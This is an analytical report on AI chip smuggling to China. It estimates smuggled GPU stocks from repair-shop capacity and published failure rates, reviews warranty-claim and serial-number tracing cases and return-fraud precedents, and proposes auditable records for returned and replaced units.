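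The best count of broken chips comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff replaced four of Delta's 448 A100s in 895 days because they would no longer boot, and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days after memory errors that the chips' built-in recovery could not fix. That makes six replacements in about 1,340 GPU-years (one GPU installed for one year), or 0.45% of installed chips a year. Avellar and Grunewald use this rate to argue that occasionally recalling a randomly chosen chip for inspection would add little to the swaps data centers already make.

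Six replacements are a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.16% to 1% a year (95% confidence interval, calculated here). The rate for the H100s alone is 0.8%, but it is based on only two replacements. The H100s were also new and ran at around 20% utilization early in their deployment, whereas some H100s in China have run around the clock for years.

Replacements were also rare compared with errors on Delta. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, or about 3,700 for each GPU replaced. Staff cleared many of these errors by resetting the GPU or rebooting its server, which in one case took 23 hours.

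An older, cheaper cluster had a similar rate. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) covers a year of running 128 V100s, the generation before the A100. Eight of the 58 incidents required a new device, and only one of those devices was a GPU. That is 0.8% of the GPUs in a year, based on a single failure.

Counts of crashes are much higher. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s (Lablup, 2026, *From Detection to Recovery*). At that rate, 17% of the GPUs would die in a year if each interruption were caused by a different GPU dying. But many of the interruptions had other causes, and a GPU that crashes a job often works again after a restart.

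Newer data from Meta show how much the failure rate depends on which causes are counted. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about 10% per GPU per year. The paper attributes 32% of the interruptions to a GPU's memory, computing circuits or thermal parts, and counting only those lowers the rate to 3.3%. Some interruptions listed under other headings also involved GPUs. But one bad machine can cause many interruptions, so interruptions can outnumber faulty GPUs. Staff traced 37 cases of corrupted calculations to just seven servers. The paper also gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which is about 29% per GPU per year, almost three times the 10% from the recurring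 job.

Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, also reports on 504 of the newer B200s. They had 17 failure events in 55 days. The GPU's driver recorded an error code in ten of these, a rate of 13% per GPU per year. For all ten codes, Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server, so none of these GPUs may have gone to a repair workshop.

Some papers describe failures in terms that are easy to mistake for repairs. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a faster way to resume training, calls a failure "fatal" if the hardware needs a reset, a repair or a replacement before reuse, so a GPU with a fatal failure may need only a reset and be working again in minutes. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as finding hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of eight-GPU servers, and each failure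 involved a single GPU, the rate per GPU would be 3% to 7.5% a year.

The highest rates come from Reuters' industry sources. Their estimate of one repair every two to five years means that 20% to 50% of a fleet needs a repair each year. "Repair" is broad here, since the workshops' services include fan repairs and software testing, which would not appear in Delta's count of replaced GPUs. The sources' view may also have been skewed, because people who repair GPUs see the broken ones and have to guess how many others are still running.

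### From repairs to a number of chips

The estimate itself is one division:

stock = repairs per year ÷ share of the stock repaired per year

The two Shenzhen firms said they could repair up to 500 and 200 chips a month, or up to 8,400 a year combined. The table shows how many chips would have to be in use to produce that many repairs at each failure rate.

| Evidence | What counts as a failure | Yearly rate per GPU | Implied stock |
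|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 and H100 | Staff replaced the GPU | 0.45% | 1.9 million |
| 128 V100s | Staff replaced the GPU | 0.8% | 1.1 million |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption attributed to a GPU | 3.3% | 250,000 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Any unexpected interruption | 10% | 80,000 |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | GPU error code | 13% | 64,000 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | Any unexpected interruption | 17% | 49,000 |
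| Reuters' sources | GPU needs repair | 20% to 50% | 42,000 to 16,800 |

Reading any of these totals as a number of smuggled chips requires five assumptions:

1. **The firms repair as many chips as they say they can.** Both figures are maximums, and a firm looking for customers has a reason to sound busy.
2. **Each repair is on a different chip.** Some units come back, and this method would count the Zhengzhou board with six repairs as six cards.
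3. **Every repaired chip is a smuggled one.** Some of the firms' work is on A100s and other chips that may have reached China lawfully.
4. **No broken chip goes anywhere else.** About ten other firms reportedly do the same work. Some owners presumably make their own repairs or cannibalize dead modules for parts. Chips with memory faults may be especially likely to go missing from the count, because the memory in an H100 is so hard to replace. Memory was also the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's newer data, at 23%.
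5. **The failure rate fits this particular fleet.** It has to describe chips of the same age, used as heavily, whose owners take them to a workshop for the same kinds of fault.

If the first three assumptions are wrong, the estimate is too high; if the fourth is wrong, it is too low. If the two firms work at half capacity, half of the chips they repair are smuggled, and they do a third of all such repairs in the country, there would be 6,300 repairs of smuggled chips a year. At the rates from Reuters' sources, that implies a stock of 12,600 to 31,500 chips. This is close to the original range only because the invented corrections roughly cancel out. At the same rates, the national totals worked out earlier, of 14,400 to 72,000 repairs a year, would give a stock of 28,800 to 360,000 chips.

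The failure rate is an even larger source of error. The figure of 1.9 million is almost certainly too high, because Delta's rate counts only faults that led to a replacement. An owner in China with no warranty will also pay for many smaller repairs, so the share of chips sent to a workshop each year should be well above 0.45%. The rates from Reuters' sources, by contrast, may be too high. If a chip runs for at least two years before it needs attention, one smuggled in 2024 would not have reached a workshop by July 2025. Repairs in 2025 would then come mostly from the smaller number of chips that arrived in 2022 and 2023, and dividing those repairs by 20% or 50% would miss most of the later arrivals. The true rate for H100s in China could plausibly be 2% or 20%, and there is no good public evidence for choosing between the two.

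The evidence that smuggled chips are present is much stronger, because it does not depend on a failure rate. H100s had no lawful route in 2025, so even one in a repair shop was strong evidence of a violation, and two firms that mostly repair H100s must have seen many. If they worked at a quarter of their stated capacity, only half of the jobs were H100s, and each H100 came in twice a year, they would still have handled about 500 different ones. This low estimate depends on the accuracy of what the two firms told Reuters.

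Independent estimates of smuggling use other evidence, such as reported deals and court cases. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That is one year's flow, while the repair method estimates all smuggled chips in use, so the two are not directly comparable. But the formula can also show what repair rate a given stock would imply. If 140,000 smuggled chips were in use, 8,400 repairs would mean that the two firms repaired 6% of them each year. With 300,000 chips the share would be 2.8%, and with 10,000 it would be an implausible 84%. The repair figures are therefore compatible with most of the range.

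More recent figures concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), customs data show that Megaspeed imported more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, while Nvidia's records list about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 is not an estimate of smuggling, since Nvidia's records may, for example, omit GPUs that Megaspeed bought inside other companies' servers. Nvidia says its checks found no sign of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Still, the unexplained gap for this one customer is larger than the 42,000 chips that the repair method gives for the whole country at a 20% rate.

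### Warranty claims as a detector

A warranty claim can be more useful to an investigator than a count of repairs because it links a serial number to a company and an address. Three patterns in such claims could point to diversion.

**The claim comes from the wrong place.** Suppose a builder sold an H100 to the operator near Kuala Lumpur, and a company in Shenzhen later asks for a replacement. If the builder compares the claimant and return address with its sales record, it will see the mismatch at once. A buyer several steps removed from the smuggler is the most likely to make this mistake, and may believe the dealer's assurance that the GPU is still under warranty. An experienced smuggler would send the GPU back to Malaysia and claim in the first buyer's name, or not claim at all.

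Most mismatches probably have innocent causes. A maintenance firm in Singapore may handle returns for a Malaysian data center, a parent company may file claims for its subsidiaries, or the operator may have lawfully sold the server. Even an address in China may be legitimate if the chip went there under license. The builder would have to ask where the GPU had been running and check whether the documents supported the answer.

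Warranty lookups might reveal more than claims do, since a dealer in Shenzhen might well check a second-hand H100 before buying it. If Nvidia logs the serial number and network address of each lookup, it could notice that someone in China had looked up a GPU it sold to Malaysia. That would only be a lead, because the dealer could have copied the serial number from an advertisement.

**One serial number appears twice.** A builder might receive claims for the same serial number from Penang and Shenzhen, or a claim for a GPU that its depot scrapped a year earlier. In either case, someone may have copied a label to make a smuggled GPU look legal. In the Super Micro case, labelled dummy servers allegedly stood in for machines already in China. A warranty claim from the Chinese users could have placed the same serial number in two countries.

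A serial number can also appear more than once for ordinary reasons. A clerk may mistype a digit, the same GPU may fail twice, or a supplier may repair a returned unit and send it to another customer. Several GPUs on one board can also share a serial number. Dates help to separate these cases. A GPU that fails in Penang in March and in Osaka in November may have passed through a replacement pool, but it can't have been running in both cities in the same week.

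**A large fleet has no warranty claims.** If the declared GPUs are really somewhere else, their owner may not dare to return broken ones. A lack of claims is much stronger evidence of this in a large fleet than in a small one. If GPUs fail independently at a steady rate, the number of failures in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−nr), where n is the number of GPUs and r is the yearly replacement rate. The table uses Delta's rate of 0.45% and the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.16%.

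| Declared GPUs | Expected replacements at 0.45% | Chance of none | Expected replacements at 0.16% | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 64% | 0.16 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.1% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 45 | Practically zero | 16 | Less than one in a million |

An operator with 10,000 GPUs should therefore replace about 45 a year, and if it replaces none, chance is not a reasonable explanation. For an operator with 1,000 GPUs, the probability of a year without a replacement is about 1% if Delta's rate is right, but nearly 20% if the true rate is at the low end. With 100 GPUs, a year without a replacement is the most likely outcome.

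Real failures also tend to be concentrated in a few machines, so a year with none is more likely than the formula suggests. In Lablup's cluster, operators sometimes kept unreliable servers out of training jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. An operator that happened to receive no bad servers could see far fewer failures in a year than the average implies.

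False alarms would be common if a supplier applied the test to many small fleets. If 20 of 1,000 operators, each with 1,000 GPUs, had diverted all their chips and never made a claim, the test would flag all 20. At Delta's rate, about 11 of the 980 honest operators would also have no replacements in a year, so roughly two thirds of the operators flagged would be smugglers. At the lower rate, about 190 honest operators would have no replacements, and fewer than one in ten of those flagged would be smugglers. The figure of 20 is invented, but the example shows why a year without claims from a fleet of this size could justify little more than a phone call.

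A fleet with no warranty claims may also have had many failures that the supplier never heard about. The most common reason could be that the claims went to another company. If an operator sends all its returns through Supermicro, Nvidia would see no claims from that operator unless Supermicro passed on the serial numbers. Other operators pay an outside maintenance firm that brings its own parts, or take replacements from local spares. Some reset a faulty GPU and keep using it when a stricter operator would have returned it. Some GPUs may still be in their crates or be out of warranty. An honest operator with 10,000 GPUs can usually settle the question by producing its maintenance contract and the serial numbers of the units it has swapped.

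The test is much worse at finding partial diversion. If the operator had moved half of the 10,000 GPUs to China, it should make 22 or 23 claims a year instead of 45. But 22 claims would also be normal for a complete fleet with a replacement rate of 0.22%, which is consistent with Delta's data. Nvidia could do better than an outsider, because it can presumably compare an operator with hundreds of others that use the same model. Even so, random variation would hide the diversion of 500 or 1,000 GPUs. A careful smuggler could also keep enough working GPUs at the declared site to produce a believable number of claims.

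### How reporters traced a rack in Shanghai

The clearest public example of a serial number linking hardware in China to a particular sale came in November 2026. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and pledged an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 as collateral. This rack contains 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. The bank's filings gave the rack's serial number and placed it in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's investigation.

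*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's reporters entered the serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte was the builder. The database did not identify the buyer, and Gigabyte at first declined to do so, citing company policy. On 30 November, three days after Bloomberg published, Gigabyte announced that it had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) adds that Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. EconoTimes reports that the shipment to Malaysia had an export license.

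The trace therefore needed records from three organizations: a bank's description of its collateral, a warranty database and a builder's sales file. No repair or warranty claim was involved. The warranty database mattered because outsiders with only a number could use it to find the name of a company to ask.

The chain has two weak points. First, the public evidence for the rack's location is the loan paperwork, and borrowers sometimes pledge equipment they don't have. Shuoyao seems unlikely to have invented the rack, since the serial number belonged to a real one that Gigabyte had sold only a year before, but it could have copied the number from someone else's documents. Second, the serial number identifies the rack, not necessarily the 72 GPUs now inside it.

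Dates matter as much as serial numbers. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023, so it could not show that anyone had broken the rules. The purchase date does not matter for the Shanghai rack, because Blackwell chips have always needed a license for China.

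Loan filings may be a better place to look for smuggled chips than warranty claims. The owner of a smuggled rack has reason to hide its serial number from Nvidia, but a bank wants to know exactly what it can seize if the borrower defaults. A second company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a state-owned leasing firm in late 2025. According to Chinese central bank records reviewed by Reuters, companies linked to Alice Huang used up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment to raise money. At $14 million a rack, that would equal about 19 racks, although the loan on Shuoyao's rack may have been for less than its market price.

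Serial numbers often help only after the fact, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). About a year passed between the server's sale to Malaysia and Bloomberg's report, and Gigabyte believes it sent the same customer more small shipments during that time.

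## Whether repair and returns help smuggling

Repair might help smugglers by keeping their chips running or by giving them cover to take new chips out of lawful data centers, though little smuggling has yet been found through repair records. Workshops that repair smuggled chips certainly exist, but how much they add to smuggling has to be estimated. There seems to be no public case of an AI chip reaching China through a return.

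### How many chips repair saves

Suppose a Chinese buyer installs 10,000 smuggled chips, 20% of the working ones fail each year, and nobody can fix the failed ones. After three years, 10,000 × 0.8³ = 5,120 still work. If workshops fix 70% of the failures, the fleet loses 6% a year, and 10,000 × 0.94³, or about 8,300, still work after three years. The 70% is an assumption, because no workshop seems to have published a success rate for H100s. The table repeats the calculation for some of the failure rates discussed earlier.

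| Yearly failure rate | Working after three years without repair | Working if 70% of failures are fixed | Chips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% (replacements on Delta) | 9,866 | 9,960 | 94 |
| 3.3% (Meta, interruptions attributed to a GPU) | 9,042 | 9,706 | 664 |
| 10% (Meta, all unexpected interruptions) | 7,290 | 9,127 | 1,837 |
| 20% (low end of Reuters' sources) | 5,120 | 8,306 | 3,186 |

Repair hardly matters at Delta's failure rate, but it saves almost a third of the fleet at the 20% rate from Reuters' sources. That saving is probably an overestimate, because the calculation treats every failure as permanent unless a workshop fixes it, and the 20% includes minor faults that an owner could fix without help.

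On the other hand, GPUs work in groups of eight. If GPUs failed at random at the 20% rate and nobody fixed them, only about one server in 200 would still have all eight working after three years. The owner would have to move the working GPUs into 640 full servers and leave the other 610 empty.

Repair is cheap compared with buying another chip. In the 20% case, workshops would make about 3,950 successful repairs over the three years. At the larger Shenzhen firm's top fee of $2,800, these would cost $11 million, or roughly $3,500 for each extra chip still running at the end. Thubron reported that an H100 cost at least $45,000 on the black market in 2025. A worn H100 is worth less than a new one, but repair costs so much less than replacement that an owner would nearly always try it first.

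Repair adds much less to the smuggler's profit. Over three years, the repaired fleet would provide about 25% more working time than the unrepaired one, so a buyer planning for that period should pay at most about 25% more per chip if repair is available. Black-market markups are far larger. Ferreira found B300 servers offered at five to six times the US price, even though there is no public account of a Chinese workshop repairing a B300. Smuggling the newest chips is evidently profitable without a repair trade.

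Repair also replaces some smuggling. To keep 10,000 chips running at a 20% failure rate, an owner needs 2,000 new ones a year without repair and 600 with it. Workshops therefore raise the value of each smuggled chip but reduce the number that existing owners need. When chips are scarce, smugglers can presumably sell every chip they get across the border, so repair mainly increases the computing power in China rather than the number of chips smuggled.

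### Nvidia's "nonstarter" claim

Nvidia says smuggled chips are a bad investment because it will not support them. In the July 2025 report on BNN Bloomberg, a spokesperson said that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Jensen Huang has argued that nobody can service or update a grey-market cluster, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it implies that smuggling will fail even without tighter controls on Nvidia's sales.

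Chinese buyers have not behaved as if this were true. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 169,000 chips into China in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. By the end of 2025, the cumulative total was equivalent to 660,000 H100s (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of China's AI computing power. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, although courts have not yet tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China.

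Chinese state buyers have accepted the lack of support too. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found that the Chinese military was still acquiring A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s years after the controls began. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

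Prices are harder to interpret. An eight-GPU B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million ($1 million) by April 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By early December the price had reached $3 million, according to 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers were sold out and that buyers who wanted a server immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. Much of the increase reflects the crackdown on smuggling, so it does not show that demand grew. Still, buyers would not bid up hardware that was useless without Nvidia's help. The clearest example is the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Nvidia provides no repairs for restricted products, yet the price of A100 servers in China tripled in roughly half a year, as James reported.

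Nvidia's economic argument has some merit. In April 2026, when a B300 server cost 7 million yuan, the highest rent The Standard reported was 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, an owner would have needed 37 months to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity or staff. If several GPUs failed in the second year and nobody could fix them, the owner would probably lose money. Many large Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions, so this risk may fall on smaller firms that buy servers and rent them out.

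Nvidia also said in April that diversion is "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. Nvidia could be right about complete racks. The B300 only began shipping in September 2025, so owners in China have had little time to find out. But "nonstarter" is wrong for the A100 and H100, which Chinese owners have run for years and now pay workshops to fix.

### Four ways a return could leak a chip

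Diversion through returns would work differently, because the chip would come out of a lawful supply chain with a repair as the explanation.

| Route | What would happen | Public case involving AI chips | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| False defect claim | A customer reports a fault that does not exist and receives another unit | None found | Frauds against Cisco and Apple |
| Replaced unit never sent back | The supplier ships a replacement and does not recover the old unit | None found | Frauds against Cisco |
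| Failed unit written off and resold | A company scraps a unit that somebody else repairs | None traced back to a return | Salvaged processors in Chinese workshops |
| Repair as the reason for a shipment | Papers describe a cross-border shipment as a repair or replacement | None found | False papers for a different license exception |

The resale of written-off units is the most likely of these to be happening already, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. A data center can sell a dead H100 as scrap in good faith, and a dealer can resell it to someone able to repair it. GamersNexus found that Chinese repair shops already salvage processors from dead boards, but nobody has publicly traced a particular accelerator from a warranty return or a data center's scrap pile to a new user in China.

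Investigators have mostly looked elsewhere, so the lack of known cases involving returns is not strong evidence that returns are free of smuggling. But they have found a great deal of smuggling by other means. Epoch AI lists twelve alleged diversion cases covering about 157,000 chips, and reports that the known cases all went through middlemen. C4ADS describes three pathways, which are purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and India, and companies with opaque ownership. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving companies that appeared legitimate, Southeast Asian transit points and relabeled goods.

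A likely reason is that buying new chips under a false name is simpler. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. At eight GPUs per baseboard, the order could have supplied 480 GPUs. Hao Global's representative, Hsu, had told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States. The real buyer was in Shenzhen, according to The Wire China, and a courier flew the shipment from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong the following month. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s by May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

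False warranty claims could not easily supply as many GPUs as Hao Global could get from one order. At Delta's replacement rate, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would make about 45 honest claims a year. If it invented enough faults to double that number, it would gain 45 extra GPUs a year and need more than ten years to match the order.

Other recent cases also involve false destinations. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026. They say that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and that an attempt to send 56 more failed. PBS reports that the defendants include an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors call the "key figure" in authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs. The defendants in a November 2025 US indictment allegedly lied about where GPUs were going and received more than $3.89 million from China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the government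 is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s in that case.

Buying new chips is becoming harder, though. By July 2026, Nvidia's list of approved buyers in Asia excluded more than half of its previous customers there, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Next Web. The November rule then added license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. An operator already on Nvidia's list, whose replacements can be shipped under License Exception RPL, might become more useful to a smuggler than a new front company that cannot place an order.

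### Fraudulent returns at Cisco and Apple

Return fraud is well documented for other electronics. In the largest case of return fraud against Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, Iheanyi Frank Chinasa manufactured counterfeit Cisco parts. He or his partner, Robert Chambliss, then reported trouble with a product under warranty. Cisco sent a genuine replacement, and they returned a counterfeit as the defective part. In 2011, a court in Virginia sentenced Chinasa to 84 months in prison and ordered the two men to pay $18,761,825 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison for Defrauding Cisco Systems* (2011).

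Vaughn Simon of Texas defrauded Cisco without using counterfeits. He obtained valid serial numbers for other people's products, claimed under false identities that the products had failed, and promised to return them once the replacements arrived. Between November 2014 and June 2017, he and two partners made 284 false claims to Cisco, of which 209 succeeded. They sold the replacement hardware, which was worth more than $1.7 million, or about $8,100 per successful claim. The IRS's *Texas man sentenced for defrauding Cisco Systems and other companies* (2022) credits Cisco's internal investigators with uncovering the scheme. Simon was sentenced to 15 months in prison, and one partner to four years and eight months.

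A smaller case shows how a supplier can fail to recover the old part. A Connecticut man named Stanland obtained Cisco replacement parts with retail prices of $500 to $8,600 and sold them. He sent back either nothing or another brand's parts, costing Cisco $834,307, according to Daily Voice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024) describes a case in which Onur Aksoy agreed to pay Cisco $100 million. Aksoy sold counterfeit equipment to customers, so his case is not a precedent for returns.

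The Apple frauds involved many more units, each worth much less. Haotian Sun, Pengfei Xue and their partners submitted more than 6,000 counterfeit iPhones for repair between May 2017 and September 2019, hoping Apple would exchange them for genuine ones. The phones came from Hong Kong and carried false serial numbers or other device identifiers. Apple lost more than $2.5 million, or a little over $400 per counterfeit. A judge sentenced Sun to 57 months in prison and Xue to 54, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Multimillion Dollar Scheme to Defraud Apple Inc. out of 6,000 iPhones*, which also describes the scheme and the losses.

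Two related prosecutions are also relevant to export controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a man named Wu took part in a similar fraud for about three and a half years, and his group sent the genuine replacements to partners overseas. Three brothers named Liao led a group that exchanged counterfeits across North America using many false names and email accounts, according to the IPR Center's *International Trafficker of Counterfeit Apple Products, Sentenced*.

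### What carries over to AI chips

Simon's 74% success rate shows that a valid serial number proves little when the supplier ships a replacement before seeing the failed unit. Server builders that offer advance replacement take the same risk. Chinasa's counterfeits show that receiving a return also proves little until somebody tests what is in the box.

People in the AI server trade have allegedly used lookalike servers already. *Deception, 'dummy servers' enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the defendants repeatedly deceived corporate compliance staff and US export officials. The dummy servers allegedly fooled inspectors at a customer's site, but a repair depot that only compares labels with a list could be fooled the same way.

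The differences mostly favor the supplier. Lenovo's price to Hao Global works out to at least $22,500 per GPU, almost three times the average value of Simon's claims. A claim of that size justifies an hour of an engineer's time, and Nvidia and the builders already ask for log files before they approve a return. They also have far fewer customers than Apple, so a group that made 209 false claims for H100s would presumably attract attention well before the last one. If the returned unit still starts, attestation can show whether it is genuine. That would catch a counterfeit, but not a customer who returns a genuine dead chip in place of a working one.

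Smugglers also have a different motive. Simon and Sun wanted free goods to sell, whereas a smuggler has customers willing to pay several times the US price and mainly lacks permission to export. A false claim would help a smuggler mostly with the paperwork, because the replacement would keep the number of GPUs at the declared data center correct after one had left. But the supplier's records would show that the failed unit never came back, or that the returned unit did not match. That is harder to hide for one $22,500 module than for one iPhone among thousands.

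### Export penalties involving parts

No published BIS penalty seems to be based on License Exception RPL or on the repair of an AI chip, but BIS has penalized other violations. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced over twelve months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Most of that came from Applied Materials, which BIS fined $252 million for shipping chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary, and from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, which agreed to pay $95 million to BIS and the Department of Justice.

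The closest case from the chip industry concerns polyvinyl alcohol brushes, which factories use to clean silicon wafers and replace as they wear out. Coastal, a California company, sold $400,088 worth of them to two units of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that are on the Entity List, according to Mondaq. In April 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, but suspended it. KPMG (2026) reports that the company committed 18 violations over three years, had no formal export compliance program, and stopped the sales when BIS told it that they required a license. The sales were violations because of who the customers were, so the case does not test the conditions of RPL, but it shows that BIS will pursue sales of cheap, simple parts.

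In another settlement, a US company agreed to pay $1.6 million over refiner plates, which are parts that wear out with use, typically in pulp and paper mills. It had sold them to a foreign company that sent them on to Russia, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

A third case is closer to the route in which a false document justifies a shipment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an exporter shipped military aircraft parts to Malaysia and South Korea under License Exception STA, which requires a signed statement from the customer before shipment. The exporter never obtained one, and when BIS asked for a copy, the exporter told the customer to back-date the form. RPL also relies on private paperwork, such as a customer's statement about what will happen to the old unit. BIS would normally see false paperwork only if it asked for it.

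The lack of RPL cases could mean that companies follow the rule, that the sums are too small to pursue, or that nobody checks. Nothing in the public record favors one of these explanations over the others.

### Lawful owners and the independent workshops

The repair trade also serves lawful owners, including those who bought A100s, A800s or H800s before US controls stopped the sales. Many of these chips are now old enough to need repair, and their owners use the same workshops as owners of smuggled H100s. If the workshops closed, lawful owners would lose computing power too, and some might buy replacements on the black market.

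Nvidia's refusal to repair restricted products may have helped the workshops grow. An owner in Shanghai whose lawful A100 fails has little choice but to pay an independent repairer. Each job gives the repairer practice and adds to its stock of salvaged parts. Both are just as useful for repairing a smuggled A100, and partly useful for an H100. If Nvidia or an authorized partner serviced the lawful chips, where US rules allow it, the workshops would lose some of that income, and Nvidia would see the serial numbers of chips inside China.

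The effect would probably be modest. The Shenzhen firms mostly repair H100s, and Nvidia could not lawfully have serviced smuggled ones under any policy. Owners of those chips would still need independent repairers and, at 2025 prices, could afford to pay them much more.

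## How return paths could be made auditable

A return path is auditable if an outsider can confirm that every unit a supplier sent out came back, was destroyed, or is still where it should be. The outsider could be a BIS official, a hired auditor or an investigator from the maker. They have to match individual units rather than totals, because the replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly kept the totals correct. Some of the evidence also has to come from someone other than the operator.

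Suppliers' published return terms for AI chips do not require this. But the operator's repair ticket, the builder's return file and the depot's test notes already contain most of the facts, so the main task is to link these records.

### The record of one return

In this example, GPU A is the failed H100 near Kuala Lumpur and GPU B is its replacement. The table uses invented entries to show what a complete record of the exchange could contain. A key fingerprint is a short code computed from the public half of a GPU's identity key.

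| Field | Example entry | Who enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed unit | GPU A: label serial number and key fingerprint | Operator |
| Position | Server serial number, slot 5 | Operator |
| Fault | Repeated memory errors; GPU still starts | Operator |
| Last valid attestation | 2 March, in the server | Operator |
| Replacement | GPU B: label serial number and key fingerprint | Builder |
| Arrival of the replacement | 6 March, data center near Kuala Lumpur | Operator |
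| Holders of the failed unit | Courier from 9 March; builder's depot in Taiwan from 13 March | Each recipient, on receipt |
| Identity check at the depot | 14 March, same key as on 2 March | Depot |
| Fate of the failed unit | Repaired, added to the replacement pool on 2 April | Depot |

Each recipient makes its own entry in the record when the GPU arrives, so the operator remains responsible until another party accepts the unit. The field for the unit's fate should allow only a few answers, such as repaired, stripped for parts, destroyed, still on site or missing. It should not allow "case closed", because a supplier can close a case without getting the unit back.

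### A year's balance for 1,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator starts the year with 1,000 GPUs, all installed. During the year 40 of them fail, and the supplier replaces all 40. The 4% annual failure rate is an assumption within the wide range of published rates.

| Line | GPUs |
|---|---|
| On site on 1 January | 1,000 |
| Replacements received | + 40 |
| Failed units that a depot confirmed receiving | − 31 |
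| Failed units destroyed, with evidence | − 4 |
| **Should be on site on 31 December** | **1,005** |
| Found in servers | 1,000 |
| Found in the storeroom, awaiting shipment | 3 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **2** |

An inspector who checked only the racks would find 1,000 working GPUs and not notice that two others were missing. Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of uranium and plutonium that should be present according to the records with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". They have to tolerate a small difference because material sticks in pipes and measurements vary. GPUs can be counted exactly, so the difference should be zero, and inspectors should be able to identify the two missing GPUs by serial number.

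Perhaps the operator gave one of the two missing GPUs to a courier in August and no depot logged it, while the other went to a scrap dealer whose name nobody recorded. The auditor may be able to explain the first loss within an hour by checking the tracking number. The scrapped GPU may never be found, but the auditor knows which operator to question and can watch for its serial number in later claims.

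If operators lost two of every 1,000 exported GPUs each year, a million exported GPUs would mean 2,000 losses a year, less than 1% of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. The balance is worth doing mainly because it requires a full count, which would also expose an operator that had moved 500 working GPUs without making a warranty claim for any of them.

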